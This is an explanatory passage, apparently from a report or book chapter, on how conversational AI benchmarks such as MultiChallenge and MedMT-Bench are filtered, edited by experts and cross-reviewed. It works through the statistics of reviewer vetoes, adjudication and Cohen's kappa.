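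The best overall score on the audio benchmark has risen much more slowly. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 60.4%, Salesforce's Launa Omni 1 at 59.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.4%. Each score has a margin of error of more than four points, so they don't reliably rank the three models.

Progress has been faster among systems that reply in speech. OpenAI's GPT Realtime scored 20.4% in the original results. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 34.7% for its successor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, and 48.5% for GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI introduced in May in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.5% at its highest reasoning setting. Scale Labs also lists a score of 37.6% for the model without that label, so much of the improvement seems to come from more reasoning.

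### How a failure filter ages

The MultiChallenge filter selected dialogues that were hard for six models from 2024. Newer models don't share all of those models' weaknesses, and the 50% ceiling doesn't apply to them. As they improve, every leading model passes more of the dialogues. The dialogues they all pass no longer help to rank them, although they can still separate smaller models. With a score of about 75%, the best model fails only about 70 of the 273 dialogues, so a few of them can decide which model ranks first.

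The remaining failures also become less trustworthy as scores rise. Suppose that 5% of the dialogues in a benchmark are faulty and every model fails them, perhaps because the history lacks a necessary fact. They make up one in 15 failures for a model that scores 25%, one in five for a model that scores 75%, and half for a model that scores 90%. The filter favours such dialogues, because one that nobody can answer correctly always collects enough failures to be kept. The revision of 54 tasks was probably well timed, because ambiguities that hardly affected the ranking in 2025 could have distorted it a year later.

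Scores can also rise because models have been trained on this kind of test. The MultiChallenge dialogues are public, so they may end up in training data by accident. Developers can also create their own versions, as the Jais Team did. A model trained on these versions may become better at remembering what users want, but its score will be a less reliable guide to how it handles conversational problems that the four types don't cover.

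Builders can renew a benchmark by running the filter again with current models, much as Adversarial NLI used stronger models in its later rounds. Scores will then fall because the filter selects dialogues that these models fail. If at least three of six new panel models had to fail each dialogue, their average pass rate on the replies used for filtering would again be at most 50%, even if the same models had passed 75% of the old test. To keep old and new results comparable, builders could include some old dialogues in the new version and report scores on them separately.

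Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also left out dialogues whose scoring question was too difficult for the LLM judges of the time, and they plan to release these once automatic scoring is possible. The public benchmark therefore lacks both the easy dialogues that too few panel models failed and the hard ones that the judges couldn't score.

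## How experts review and edit the drafts

When a draft reaches human reviewers, an agent has usually claimed that a model failed somewhere in it, but nobody has checked the claim. For MultiChallenge, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues trained annotators to check whether each draft fits the definition of its failure type, whether the conversation is natural and realistic, and whether the six panel models failed for a fair reason. Annotators edited or discarded drafts that fell short on any of these. They also received editing tips and a detailed description of the workflow.

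### Does the dialogue fit its type?

The definitions contain conditions that an agent can easily miss. In an instruction retention dialogue, the user must say in the first turn that the rule applies to the whole conversation. If the user only writes "Please answer in bullet points" and asks a question, the rule might apply only to that answer, and a model that later writes in paragraphs hasn't clearly done anything wrong. An editor can fix this by adding "for the rest of this chat".

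Deciding which type a dialogue belongs to can be harder. In the restaurant dialogue, the assistant recommends telling the restaurant about the girlfriend's nut allergy. If the model later suggests a dessert with cashews, it fails to account for a fact about the user, which is a failure of inference memory. The suggestion also conflicts with the assistant's own earlier advice, which comes close to a failure of self-coherence.

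The published scores suggest that the MultiChallenge team moved several dialogues to different categories. The panel's scores fit a split of 70 dialogues for instruction retention, 118 for inference memory, 41 for versioned editing and 44 for self-coherence. The scores of the open models, which the team tested later, fit the published split of 69, 113, 41 and 50.

Since the total is the same, the simplest explanation is that reviewers reclassified at least six dialogues between the two evaluations, mostly from inference memory to self-coherence. The team may also have replaced some dialogues.

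Even a few such changes can affect the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 20 of the original 44 self-coherence dialogues, or 45%. Adding six dialogues could put its score on that type anywhere from 40% to 52%. The four types have equal weight in the overall score, so each dialogue counts for more in a type with fewer dialogues. One self-coherence dialogue is worth 0.5 points of the overall score, while one inference memory dialogue is worth only about 0.2.

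### Does it sound like a real conversation?

A planned conversation often contains a detail that is there only for the test. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and adds that he is allergic to nuts, most readers would notice that something is odd, and the model being tested might too. In the restaurant dialogue, the user mentions the allergy while choosing where to eat, as a real person probably would. An editor can often fix an out-of-place detail by moving it to a point where the user has a reason to bring it up.

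A small change like this can require others. If the editor moves the allergy from the fourth message to the second, the assistant's restaurant suggestions after the third message should take it into account. The editor then has to rewrite that reply or generate a new one, and check that the user's next message still responds to it.

Some builders restrict editing to avoid these problems. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) describes an IBM project in which people wrote and reviewed conversations for testing assistants that look up passages before they answer. Reviewers could correct the assistant's answers and change which passages counted as relevant, but they couldn't change the user's questions or add passages, because this might disrupt the conversation's flow. This rule keeps the conversation consistent, but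 a reviewer who finds a bad question can only reject the whole conversation. MultiChallenge's annotators could edit the text freely, so they could repair more.

### Was the failure fair?

A failure is unfair if a sensible assistant might have given the same reply. The table has an invented example for each of MultiChallenge's four challenge types.

| Type | Unfair failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
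| Instruction retention | The model breaks a rule that the final request makes impossible to follow | Request something that the rule allows |
| Inference memory | The model suggests an almond cake for the user's colleagues, although only his girlfriend has the allergy | Make it clear that she will eat the cake too |
| Versioned editing | The user wants "the short version" back, but two versions are short, and the model picks the wrong one | Mention something that only one version contains |
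| Self-coherence | The model contradicts an earlier assistant reply that was false | Correct the earlier reply |

Experts can check a draft by writing a reply that would pass and asking whether the user would be happy with it. If not, the problem is probably in the dialogue.

Suppose a user is repairing a bicycle while reading the instructions on a phone. In his first message, he tells the assistant to give him no more than three steps at a time for the whole conversation. They talk about tools, a worn brake pad and a squeaking chain. His final message is "I want to print this for my son. Write out the whole job of changing a tyre, from start to finish." Five of the six panel models reply with nine or more steps, which breaks the rule.

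These failures are unfair. The user set the limit because he was working from a phone, but now he wants a complete printed guide for somebody else, so he has cancelled the rule without mentioning it. A reply with three steps would follow the first message but leave the son with a useless printout. MultiChallenge's definition of instruction retention excludes later instructions that contradict the first ones, but an annotator or LLM judge who looks only for an explicit contradiction could miss this one.

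The editor changes the final message to "The chain's fine now. How do I change the back tyre?" The job still takes more than three steps, so a model that has lost track of the rule will probably list them all. But a model can now reply well by giving the first three steps and offering to continue when the user is ready.

### Why the panel has to answer again

The five failures in this example were replies to a message that no longer exists, so they don't count towards the threshold of three. The editor has to send the repaired dialogue to all six models again. If only two of them now give more than three steps, the dialogue is fair but too easy, and the editor has to discard it or make it harder. Adding a few ordinary exchanges about other repairs would put more distance between the rule and the final question. Making the rule vaguer would also produce more failures, but those failures would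 be unfair again.

After an edit, the models need to generate new replies even if the final message hasn't changed. They receive the entire history, so editing an earlier assistant turn can add or remove a reminder of the rule. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't describe how often annotators reran the panel, but they apply the threshold to finished test dialogues, so the failures should come from replies to the edited text.

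Retesting a dialogue after each edit gives it more chances to pass the filter, even if the edits don't make it harder. Suppose that each of the six models fails a certain dialogue 30% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three fail in a single run is about 26%. If the editor makes small changes that don't affect the difficulty and stops as soon as three models fail, the probability that the dialogue passes within three runs is 1 − 0.744³, or about 59%. Builders can avoid this problem by collecting one new set of replies after the last edit and applying the threshold only to that set.

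### What medical editors have to know

For MedMT-Bench, Yang and colleagues used about 20 full-time staff, all with a master's degree or doctorate from a specialised medical institution. The staff checked whether each dialogue was coherent and natural, whether it had the right labels for its medical scene and failure type, and whether the leading models' performance on it was reasonable. These checks are similar to those in MultiChallenge. The staff also had to find and correct medical errors.

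An editor without medical training can notice that a patient's age changes halfway through, or that "he" could refer to two people. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to see that a dose is ten times too high, that two drugs are dangerous together, or that advice given before an operation is wrong after it. These errors matter because every tested model receives them as input. If an earlier assistant turn recommends a dangerous combination, a good model may correct that advice instead of answering the question the builders want to score.

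Some of the dialogues also require an editor who can interpret medical images, because an agent's question about a harmless mole would sound natural even if the picture showed a melanoma. The open models' scores on the text-only questions fit a total of 285 such questions, so the other 115 test dialogues include images. The builders drew on collections of skin lesions, retinal scans and radiology examinations.

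Some errors in the drafts are deliberate, so the editors can't correct every one they find. In the dialogues that call for a clarifying question, the user may give the wrong name for a drug or disease, and the model should notice. For example, a patient might mention taking metformin for high blood pressure. Metformin is a diabetes drug, so the patient may have confused two medicines, and the model should ask about it. If an editor replaced metformin with a blood pressure drug, the model would have nothing to clarify. But if an assistant turn in the same history claims that metformin treats high blood pressure, the editor should probably correct it. The dialogues with noisy earlier turns also contain bad assistant replies on purpose, so editors need a note with each draft listing its intentional errors.

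Medical expertise is less helpful when a dialogue lacks information. The question about an unnamed symptom after surgery remained in MedMT-Bench even though specialists had reviewed the drafts. An editor who has read the scoring point can overlook the gap as easily as the agent that wrote it. Answering the final message before seeing the scoring points would help editors notice such gaps.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many medical errors the team corrected. Builders could have used that number to judge how far to trust agents to write medical conversations without specialists.

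### What the time saving includes

By starting from a synthetic draft, MultiChallenge's annotators cut the average time per dialogue from 154.4 to 73.6 minutes.

MultiChallenge reports saving 80.8 minutes of human time per finished test dialogue, but it doesn't specify whether its figures include time spent on drafts that the annotators discarded. If they don't, four discarded drafts per finished dialogue, at 20 minutes each, would use up nearly all of the saving. MedMT-Bench's editors discarded about 12 drafts for each one they kept. At that rate, seven minutes per discarded draft would cancel MultiChallenge's saving. We don't know how many drafts MultiChallenge's annotators discarded, and an experienced reader may recognise a hopeless one in two minutes.

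Figures from the IBM project give a rough estimate of how much rejected drafts reduce the time saved. Its seven in-house annotators estimated that they took about 60 to 75 minutes to write a conversation and 30 to 45 minutes to review one. They reviewed 75 LLM-written conversations and accepted 53 (71%) after making repairs. If rejected conversations took as long to review as accepted ones, each accepted conversation would take between 42 and 64 minutes of review. The actual time is probably lower, because reviewers could stop as soon as they found a reason to reject a conversation. Reviewing drafts would still save time over writing conversations, but clearly less than the review times alone suggest.

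The MultiChallenge figure may also leave out the work of designing the agents' prompts, writing the guidance and training the annotators, as well as the money spent on the models that write the drafts and the panel that answers them. The later review layers take more human time, but a dialogue written from scratch would also need them, so including them lowers the percentage of time saved more than the number of minutes saved. The setup work matters less as the benchmark grows, because the builders do most of it only once.

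### What the similarity score can and can't show

MultiChallenge's drafts are on average 74.5% similar to the finished dialogues. This score is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so it doesn't measure how much the changes mattered.

An average dialogue has about 1,230 words, so a 25-word final message is about 2% of the text. In the bicycle example, the editor made an unfair test fair by rewriting that message, but the similarity score would stay at around 98%. If an editor instead corrected one word in a user message and had a model generate a new 300-word reply, the score would fall by up to 24 points, although the editor did very little.

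The average also doesn't show whether annotators changed about a quarter of every dialogue or left most dialogues almost untouched and replaced the rest. Nor does the similarity score fall to zero when an editor replaces everything, because two unrelated English texts still share many letters in the same order. If unrelated dialogues typically had a similarity of 45% (an invented figure), the largest difference one could expect would be 55%, and the measured difference of 25.5% would be nearly half of that. The team could have provided this comparison by measuring the similarity between drafts and unrelated finished dialogues.

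### EpiBench: counting kinds of revision

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded what editors did to each draft for *EpiBench*, a set of 102 test episodes in which an AI agent answers a series of questions about research papers. The agent must find the papers, read their figures and tables, and then combine the results in a final answer without looking anything up again. GPT-5.2 drafted the questions, and five annotators with doctorates in computer science revised them.

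| Revision | Share of episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as drafted | 8% | 8 |
| Light edits, such as wording or a corrected answer | 6% | 6 |
| Final question rewritten | 27% | 28 |
| All questions rewritten | 33% | 34 |
| Whole episode rebuilt, including its papers and evidence | 26% | 27 |

The numbers come from rounded percentages, so they add up to 103.

Annotators substantially changed 86% of the episodes. They did so for 94% of the 63 hard episodes, which implies about 74% of the 39 easy ones. They removed ambiguous cases, corrected references to the wrong evidence, and checked that the last question depended on the earlier ones and that every paper was necessary. In about 28 episodes, they rewrote only the final question. These might have counted as light edits under a similarity score, although the final question is the hardest part of the test.

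This doesn't prove that MultiChallenge's drafts were better, because EpiBench's drafts had to get facts from several papers right, and its editors could start again with different papers. But the result suggests that even a good draft may need more than polishing. When an editor has to find new papers and write new questions, the draft probably saves little time. Dong and colleagues don't report how long the revisions took, so we can't compare the time saved.

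They argue that so much rewriting reduces the risk that the benchmark favours GPT-5.2's way of writing and reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5.2 also judged the answers and scored highest of the tested models. It completed 39.6% of the episodes, compared with 35.4% for Kimi K2.5, a lead of only about four episodes. Comparing GPT-5.2's lead on lightly edited episodes with its lead on rebuilt ones would test for this bias directly, but only about 14 episodes stayed close to the draft, which is too few for a reliable result.

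### Does the draft influence the editor?

People who start from a draft may accept choices they wouldn't have made themselves. None of these projects tested this directly. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues came closest, because they had people write some dialogues from scratch to measure how long it took. Reviewers who didn't know which dialogues had started as drafts could have compared the two groups for variety and realism.

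An editor can follow all the guidance and still leave the subjects the planner tends to choose in the benchmark. The finished restaurant dialogue is some indirect evidence of this, since it still contains the nut allergy from the planner's sample failure. The annotators had no particular reason to remove it, because the dialogue fits its type, sounds natural and produces fair failures, and none of the three review questions covers whether the subject is original.

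The IBM project shows a similar effect, although there the editing rules were responsible. The LLM-written conversations averaged 5.9 turns and used only 4.6 different relevant passages. The minimum recommended in an automatic check was twice as many passages as there were questions after the first, or almost ten for a conversation of that length. The external annotators' conversations averaged 7.3 different passages, and the in-house annotators' averaged 17.1. Reviewers couldn't add passages, so even the accepted LLM-written conversations remained much less varied than the human ones. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted 71% of the LLM-written conversations and 69% of the external annotators', so acceptance rates alone would not have shown the difference.

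EpiBench suggests that editors don't have to be so dependent on the draft. Its annotators were allowed to replace everything and did so in about a quarter of the episodes. Permission and enough time to start again may matter more than a general instruction to make the text natural.

### Patterns that one dialogue doesn't reveal

Even a careful editor may miss a problem that is visible only in the whole collection. Suppose 20 editors share 280 drafts, 14 each. In real conversations, 10% of users introduce an important detail with "by the way", but in the drafts 30% do. Each editor will see about four such messages instead of one or two, and each message will look normal. The full benchmark will have 84 instead of 28, and a model could learn that "by the way" introduces the detail it needs to remember.

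In the counselling study by Gong and colleagues, an LLM labelled what the counsellor was doing in each turn. The table shows two of the categories it used, for human peer support, two partly human collections and eight synthetic collections.

| Conversations | Counsellor talks about their own experience | Greetings, small talk, logistics and other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human peer support | 11.9% | 20.0% |
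| Professionals performing demonstrations | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Real counsellors' turns with an LLM's patient turns | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Eight synthetic collections | 0–2.5% | 0.4–6.1% |

Gong and colleagues say that synthetic counsellors neglect both personal experience and turns such as greetings and small talk. The evidence is weaker for personal experience, because the professionals hardly mentioned theirs either. Peer supporters may talk about themselves more than trained counsellors do. But greetings, small talk and similar turns were rarer in all eight synthetic collections than in any of the other three. Reviewers wouldn't reject a single conversation for lacking small talk, but its absence across a thousand conversations is a clear difference from how people talk.

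Small talk is relevant to memory tests because people often mention details in it that turn out to matter later. If the agents leave it out, the anchor has less ordinary conversation around it and may be easier for a model to notice.

One of the synthetic collections in the study had fairly varied emotions and counselling strategies, but its conversations followed the most uniform emotional course of all the collections. An editor who rewords the messages without changing the course of the conversation would leave that uniformity in place. The study didn't measure the effect of human editing separately, so it can't show how much of the difference a good editor would remove.

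Builders can look for such patterns by comparing the whole edited set with a sample of real conversations. They could record where the anchors appear, which subjects recur, how users begin their messages and how often users say something irrelevant. This takes little time compared with editing, and it shows the editors which specific habits to correct.

### How natural do people find the result?

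To measure realism, Feng and colleagues had people rate 300 examples from SCALE-QA, their benchmark of memory in long mixed conversations. Three people who hadn't reviewed the items during construction read each question, its four answer options and the short dialogue that contained the evidence, without seeing the correct answer. They gave the examples an average of 3.80 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

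The three raters' average naturalness scores were 4.17, 4.04 and 3.20. The gap of almost one point between the highest and lowest is about twice the gap between the most natural subject area, social situations (4.13), and the least natural, biomedicine (3.66). The choice of raters therefore affected the result more than the subject did. Because the same three people rated every subject, the ratings are more useful for comparing subjects than for deciding whether SCALE-QA is natural enough.

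There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 3.80 rating. The raters were unpaid members of the research group who knew the task, so they may have judged artificial scenarios more leniently than ordinary users would. They also read dialogues with a median of seven turns, while the tested models receive the same material inside a much longer thread on many subjects, so the ratings don't measure whether the full thread is realistic.

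The raters' answers are stronger evidence that the questions are fair. Without the answer key, the three raters chose the intended option in 99.0%, 96.3% and 91.0% of cases. At least two raters agreed in 299 of the 300 examples, and their shared answer was the intended one in 296. The rater with the lowest score also found the questions the most ambiguous, so some of that rater's mistakes may point to questions that need editing.

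The naturalness score would be easier to interpret if the raters had also scored real conversations. All 300 examples were synthetic, so we don't know whether real ones would have received 3.9 or 4.8 from the same people. Feng and colleagues had already used text from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to fill out their long threads. They could have mixed some of those conversations into the set without telling the raters which were real.

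## Independent second reviews and adjudication

Someone who has edited a dialogue for an hour or more knows which detail it depends on and what a good answer contains, so they can easily miss that a stranger would find the last message ambiguous. Before accepting a dialogue, builders therefore have it reviewed by people who didn't edit it. These reviews differ in how many people read each dialogue, what the reviewers already know, and who settles disagreements.

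### Four arrangements

For MultiChallenge, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues put each edited dialogue through two successive layers of review and accept it only if it passes both. The reviewers form a separate pool from the editors, so none of them has an interest in excusing the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. However, only dialogues that pass the first layer reach the second, so reviewers there can guess that a colleague has already approved the dialogue and may read it less critically. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't specify whether a rejected dialogue goes back to its editor for repair.

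For MedMT-Bench, Yang and colleagues use cross-review, in which two reviewers check the same dialogue and a third settles any disagreement. The reviewers presumably belong to the same medical team that edited the drafts. They can all recognise a dangerous dose, but they may also share assumptions about what can be left unstated.

In Audio MultiChallenge, specialised reviewers, an independent quality-control team and the internal research team all audit each conversation. Between them they check whether the conversation sounds natural, whether the model's failure was valid, whether the prompts are varied, and whether the recording and the scoring questions are good enough. The variety check is a useful addition because a reviewer can judge variety only by comparing many conversations. Gosai and colleagues don't explain whether every team checks all five points or whether the teams divide them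 up.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without agent-written dialogues, uses a fourth arrangement. Its 1,000 test items come from real users' interactions with a Chinese AI assistant, and about 63% include earlier turns. Ten annotators work in a ring, so every batch has two readers and every annotator shares work with two different colleagues. If the material were in ten batches, the first annotator would read batches 1 and 2, the second batches 2 and 3, and so on until the tenth read batches 10 and 1.

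The ring makes it easier to notice an annotator with unusual standards. With five fixed pairs, two lenient annotators could be paired, agree on nearly everything and look very reliable. In the ring, each of them would also share items with someone else. But annotators on opposite sides of the ring never read the same item, so a gradual change in standards around the ring could still go unnoticed.

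The annotators see the dialogue and the candidate replies but not the user's profile or the labels the builders assigned. If either annotator flags a safety or privacy problem, the item is excluded.

### Giving each reviewer a veto, or asking a third person

The rule for disagreements affects how many faulty dialogues get into the benchmark and how many sound ones the builders lose. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer misses 20% of faulty dialogues and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and that the reviewers make mistakes independently.

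If either reviewer can reject a dialogue, a faulty one gets through only when both miss the fault, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. But a sound dialogue has to pass both reviewers, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the builders lose 19% of their sound dialogues.

If a third reviewer with the same error rates settles disagreements, a faulty dialogue has two ways to get through. Both original reviewers can miss the fault (4%), or one of them can miss it and the third reviewer can miss it as well:

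0.04 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 10.4%.

The corresponding loss of sound dialogues is much smaller:

0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.8%.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 edited dialogues, of which 200 are faulty.

| Rule | Faulty dialogues accepted | Sound dialogues accepted | Faulty share of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two reviewers, either may reject | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
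| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 21 | 778 | 2.6% |

Both two-reviewer rules require about the same amount of reviewing per accepted dialogue. With successive layers, the second reviewer reads only the 760 dialogues that the first accepted, for a total of 1,760 readings, or about 2.7 per accepted dialogue. With adjudication, two people read every dialogue and a third reads the 208 disputed ones, for a total of 2,208 readings, or about 2.8 per accepted dialogue.

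The larger difference is in wasted editing. The veto discards about 130 more sound dialogues than adjudication does, or about 160 hours of work at MultiChallenge's average of 73.6 minutes per dialogue. Builders can avoid much of this waste by returning rejected dialogues for repair, but then somebody has to spend time on dialogues that were already sound.

If each of the three teams behind Audio MultiChallenge could veto a conversation and had these error rates, together they would let through only 0.8% of the faulty conversations but reject 27% of the sound ones.

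A veto makes sense when a missed fault would do serious harm and replacements are easy to find. Hong and colleagues started with 71,221 user sessions and needed 1,000 items, so they could drop anything that even one person considered unsafe. A veto is harder to justify for naturalness, which is partly a matter of taste. If every reviewer can remove whatever sounds odd to them, the remaining dialogues may sound alike. Builders could therefore use a veto for medical errors and missing information, and a third opinion for style.

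Teams could also weigh each objection by how confident the reviewer is. Before the human review, Hong and colleagues have three LLM critics assess whether each session is worth keeping. A highly confident critic can reject a session alone, while a less confident objection needs support from another critic. The automatic stage rejected 32.7% of sessions. The same rule could work for human reviewers, who often have vague doubts that don't justify a veto but shouldn't be ignored.

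### Faults that every reviewer misses

These calculations are optimistic because they assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Some faults are harder for everyone to find, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose that 10% of the faults are invisible to all reviewers, while each reviewer still misses 20% of the faults overall. Each must then miss one in nine of the visible faults, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If either reviewer may reject, the share of faulty dialogues that gets through is

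0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1%,

instead of 4%. With a third reviewer for disagreements it is 13.1%, instead of 10.4%.

In the example with 1,000 dialogues, the veto would now let through 22 faulty dialogues and adjudication would let through 26. The veto also accepts fewer sound dialogues, so about 3.3% of the accepted set would be faulty under both rules. Even a modest number of shared blind spots can therefore cancel the veto's advantage in quality, while the veto still rejects as many sound dialogues as before.

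Adjudication also misses errors on which the first two reviewers agree, because the third reviewer never sees them. The MedMT-Bench question about an unnamed symptom after surgery may be an example. Two reviewers who had read the scoring point would know that the patient meant nausea and could easily accept the question.

Builders can partly solve this problem by also giving the third reviewer a random sample of the dialogues that the first two accepted. The third reviewer should work from different information than they did, or at least have a different background. A third medical graduate who reads the same scoring point will probably fill in the missing symptom too, whereas someone who sees only the conversation can't.

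Reviews can also become dependent when the second reviewer knows that a colleague has approved the dialogue. If that knowledge made second-layer reviewers less careful, so that they missed 40% of the remaining faults instead of 20% (also invented figures), the share of faulty dialogues getting through would rise from 4% to 8%. Builders could measure this effect by occasionally sending the second layer dialogues that the first had rejected, without telling the reviewers which ones.

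### What agreement between reviewers measures

Two reviewers can agree on most dialogues just because most dialogues are good. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares how often the reviewers agreed with how often they would have agreed if each had kept the same acceptance rate but chosen dialogues at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

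Suppose Anna and Ben each review the same 100 dialogues.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna accepts | 80 | 8 |
| Anna rejects | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 dialogues, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. Anna accepts 88 and Ben accepts 87. By chance, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 of the dialogues and both reject 0.12 × 0.13, which gives a *p*ₑ of about 0.781. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

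That kappa is low for 85% agreement. Of the 20 dialogues that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only five. If they had both accepted 43 dialogues, both rejected 42 and disagreed on 15, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

Raw agreement can be misleading, as in the safety review for UXBench Pro, where the annotators agreed on 97.1% of their judgements. They would have reached the same figure if each had flagged about 1.5% of the items and never the same ones, and kappa would then have been around zero. This may not have happened, and Hong and colleagues removed every flagged item anyway. But if two people rarely flag the same items, there are probably more unsafe items that neither noticed.

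We can use the overlap between the reviewers to estimate how many faulty dialogues both missed. Ben rejected 5 of the 12 dialogues that Anna rejected, or about 42%. If all the rejections were correct and Ben finds the same share of all faulty dialogues, his 13 rejections would imply 13 / 0.42, or about 31 faulty dialogues in total. Anna and Ben found 20 between them, so about 11 would remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

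The estimate is rough. Wrong rejections make it too high because two reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so builders should count only rejections that a third person has confirmed. Faults that no reviewer can detect make it too low. The estimate also requires both reviewers to read the full set. In MultiChallenge's successive layers, the second reviewer presumably doesn't see what the first rejected, so there is no overlap to measure. The share that the second layer rejects would still give some idea of how much the first missed.

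A high kappa doesn't guarantee that few faults remain, either. In the example with 1,000 dialogues and independent mistakes, two reviewers would have a kappa of 0.43. If no reviewer could detect 10% of the faults, kappa would rise to 0.51 because both reviewers would accept those dialogues, and nearly three times as many faulty dialogues would get past both of them.

### What builders have published about their reviews

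Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't report how many dialogues each layer rejected. Yang and colleagues don't report how often their reviewers disagreed or how often the third reviewer had to decide. They publish only the overall yield of the manual stage, which also reflects editing and the failure filter. In their account of quality control, Gosai and colleagues don't give each team's rejection rate.

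The MedMT-Bench working times give a clue about how much cross-review was possible. Yang and colleagues report that experts took an average of 250 minutes to produce a test dialogue from scratch, 70 minutes with a synthetic draft, and 45 minutes when agents had also verified the draft. At 45 minutes each, 400 dialogues take 300 hours. If those hours had to cover all 5,167 drafts that entered the manual stage, each draft would have received about three and a half minutes.

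Two people can't properly read and check a 22-round medical conversation in that time, let alone edit it. Either the 45 minutes exclude much of the time spent on rejected drafts and reviews, or most drafts didn't go through cross-review. Having one person discard the obvious failures and saving cross-review for the promising drafts would be sensible, but then a single reviewer would have made most of the rejections, and nobody would have checked them for mistakes.

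Two other projects have published detailed results. Neither tests chat dialogues, so their rates are only a rough guide to what a second review of such dialogues might find.

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine evidence from several figures in scientific papers. An expert with a background in the relevant discipline checked each of 260 tasks, and a senior reviewer examined the figures and evidence without seeing that expert's decision. A second senior reviewer settled disagreements. The team had only two senior reviewers, so each presumably ruled on disputes that involved the other.

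| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 145 | 56% |
| Accepted after minor revision | 69 | 27% |
| Accepted after major revision | 21 | 8% |
| Rejected | 25 | 10% |

The benchmark retained 235 tasks, and 24 tasks went to the third reviewer. The review led to changes or rejection in 44% of cases, even though the tasks had already passed automatic checks and experts had verified the underlying evidence before the questions were written.

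The number of disputes depends on whether one counts tasks or individual statements of evidence. A third reviewer also ruled on 81 of the 897 statements. Tasks contain fewer than four statements on average, so 24 ordinary tasks could hardly account for all 81. The count of 24 probably includes only disputes about a task as a whole.

Before adjudication, the two experts agreed on 91% of decisions about whether to accept or revise a question, with a kappa of 0.83. For the reference answers, agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.87. These are good results, but they cover only the 235 retained tasks and exclude the 25 rejected ones, where the experts may have disagreed most.

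The kappa for questions also seems high. The team revised 55 of the 235 questions. If each expert had asked for revisions at that rate, 91% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. The reported kappa may be higher because the experts asked for more revisions than the team made.

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the rules that apply to a case and use them correctly when the facts are in several files. Two annotators with subject knowledge independently solved each of the 240 items and judged it against five requirements. Solving an item is a stricter check than reading a finished solution, because the annotator gets stuck if information is missing.

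At the first review, 184 items (76.7%) met all the requirements. After revision, 228 (95%) did, and after the final round all 240 did. The table shows how many items failed each requirement in the first round, calculated from the pass rates.

| Requirement | Items that failed at first | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The files contain enough information | 20 | 0.91 |
| There is only one right answer | 33 | 0.88 |
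| The rules support the answer | 42 | 0.89 |
| The files don't contradict each other | 23 | 0.93 |
| The item requires reasoning, not just keyword matching | 49 | 0.85 |

These numbers add up to 167 failures across 56 faulty items, or about three per item. If agent-written dialogues are similar, a reviewer who finds one fault should keep looking, because fixing it may leave others.

Yuan and colleagues kept revising and rechecking the items until every one passed, so the final pass rate of 100% is weak evidence that no faults remain. Each recheck is another chance for reviewers to miss a fault that revision hasn't removed. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, a faulty item has a 4% chance of passing in one round but an 11.5% chance of passing within three. The first review's pass rate of 76.7% is more informative because it describes the items before anyone had revised them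 in response to it.

The annotators also agreed often. If both failed items at the rates in the table, a kappa of 0.85 for the last requirement means they disagreed on about 12 of the 240, which is surprisingly few for a judgement about how much reasoning an item needs. Yuan and colleagues describe no third reviewer, so it is unclear how the annotators settled their disagreements.

Reviewers of chat dialogues will probably agree less often than the annotators in these two projects. A reviewer can check a tax calculation against the rules or a scientific claim against a figure, but has no comparable source for deciding whether a worried patient would phrase a question in a certain way. The three people who rated SCALE-QA for naturalness differed by almost a point on a five-point scale, though they nearly always agreed on the right answers.

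### Errors that audits find in finished benchmarks

Builders can audit the finished items after the last review to see what the process missed. For MultiChallenge, the best evidence of missed problems is Scale AI's 2026 update, which revised 54 tasks even though every published dialogue had passed two layers of review. Some revisions only tightened a scoring question, so not all 54 had real errors. Others removed cases with several reasonable answers, which two reviewers can easily overlook if they both know the intended one. No outside audit of MultiChallenge appears to have been published.

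The human scoring also went through two layers of review. If the printed verdict that passed Gemini's pistachio galette came from the same process, a rater and two reviewers all missed the nuts or failed to correct the result.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, audited all 1,533 of its items rather than a sample. A model that had taken no part in building or verifying the items graded them, and people then checked its findings against the original conversations. The audit found problems with only 7 of the reference replies but with nearly a fifth of the written reasons for those replies.

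A correct verdict can therefore have a faulty explanation, and reviewers who check only the verdict will miss the fault. The mismatched pecan-pie explanation in MultiChallenge may be a similar case. Such errors matter if somebody later uses the explanations to train reviewers or LLM judges.

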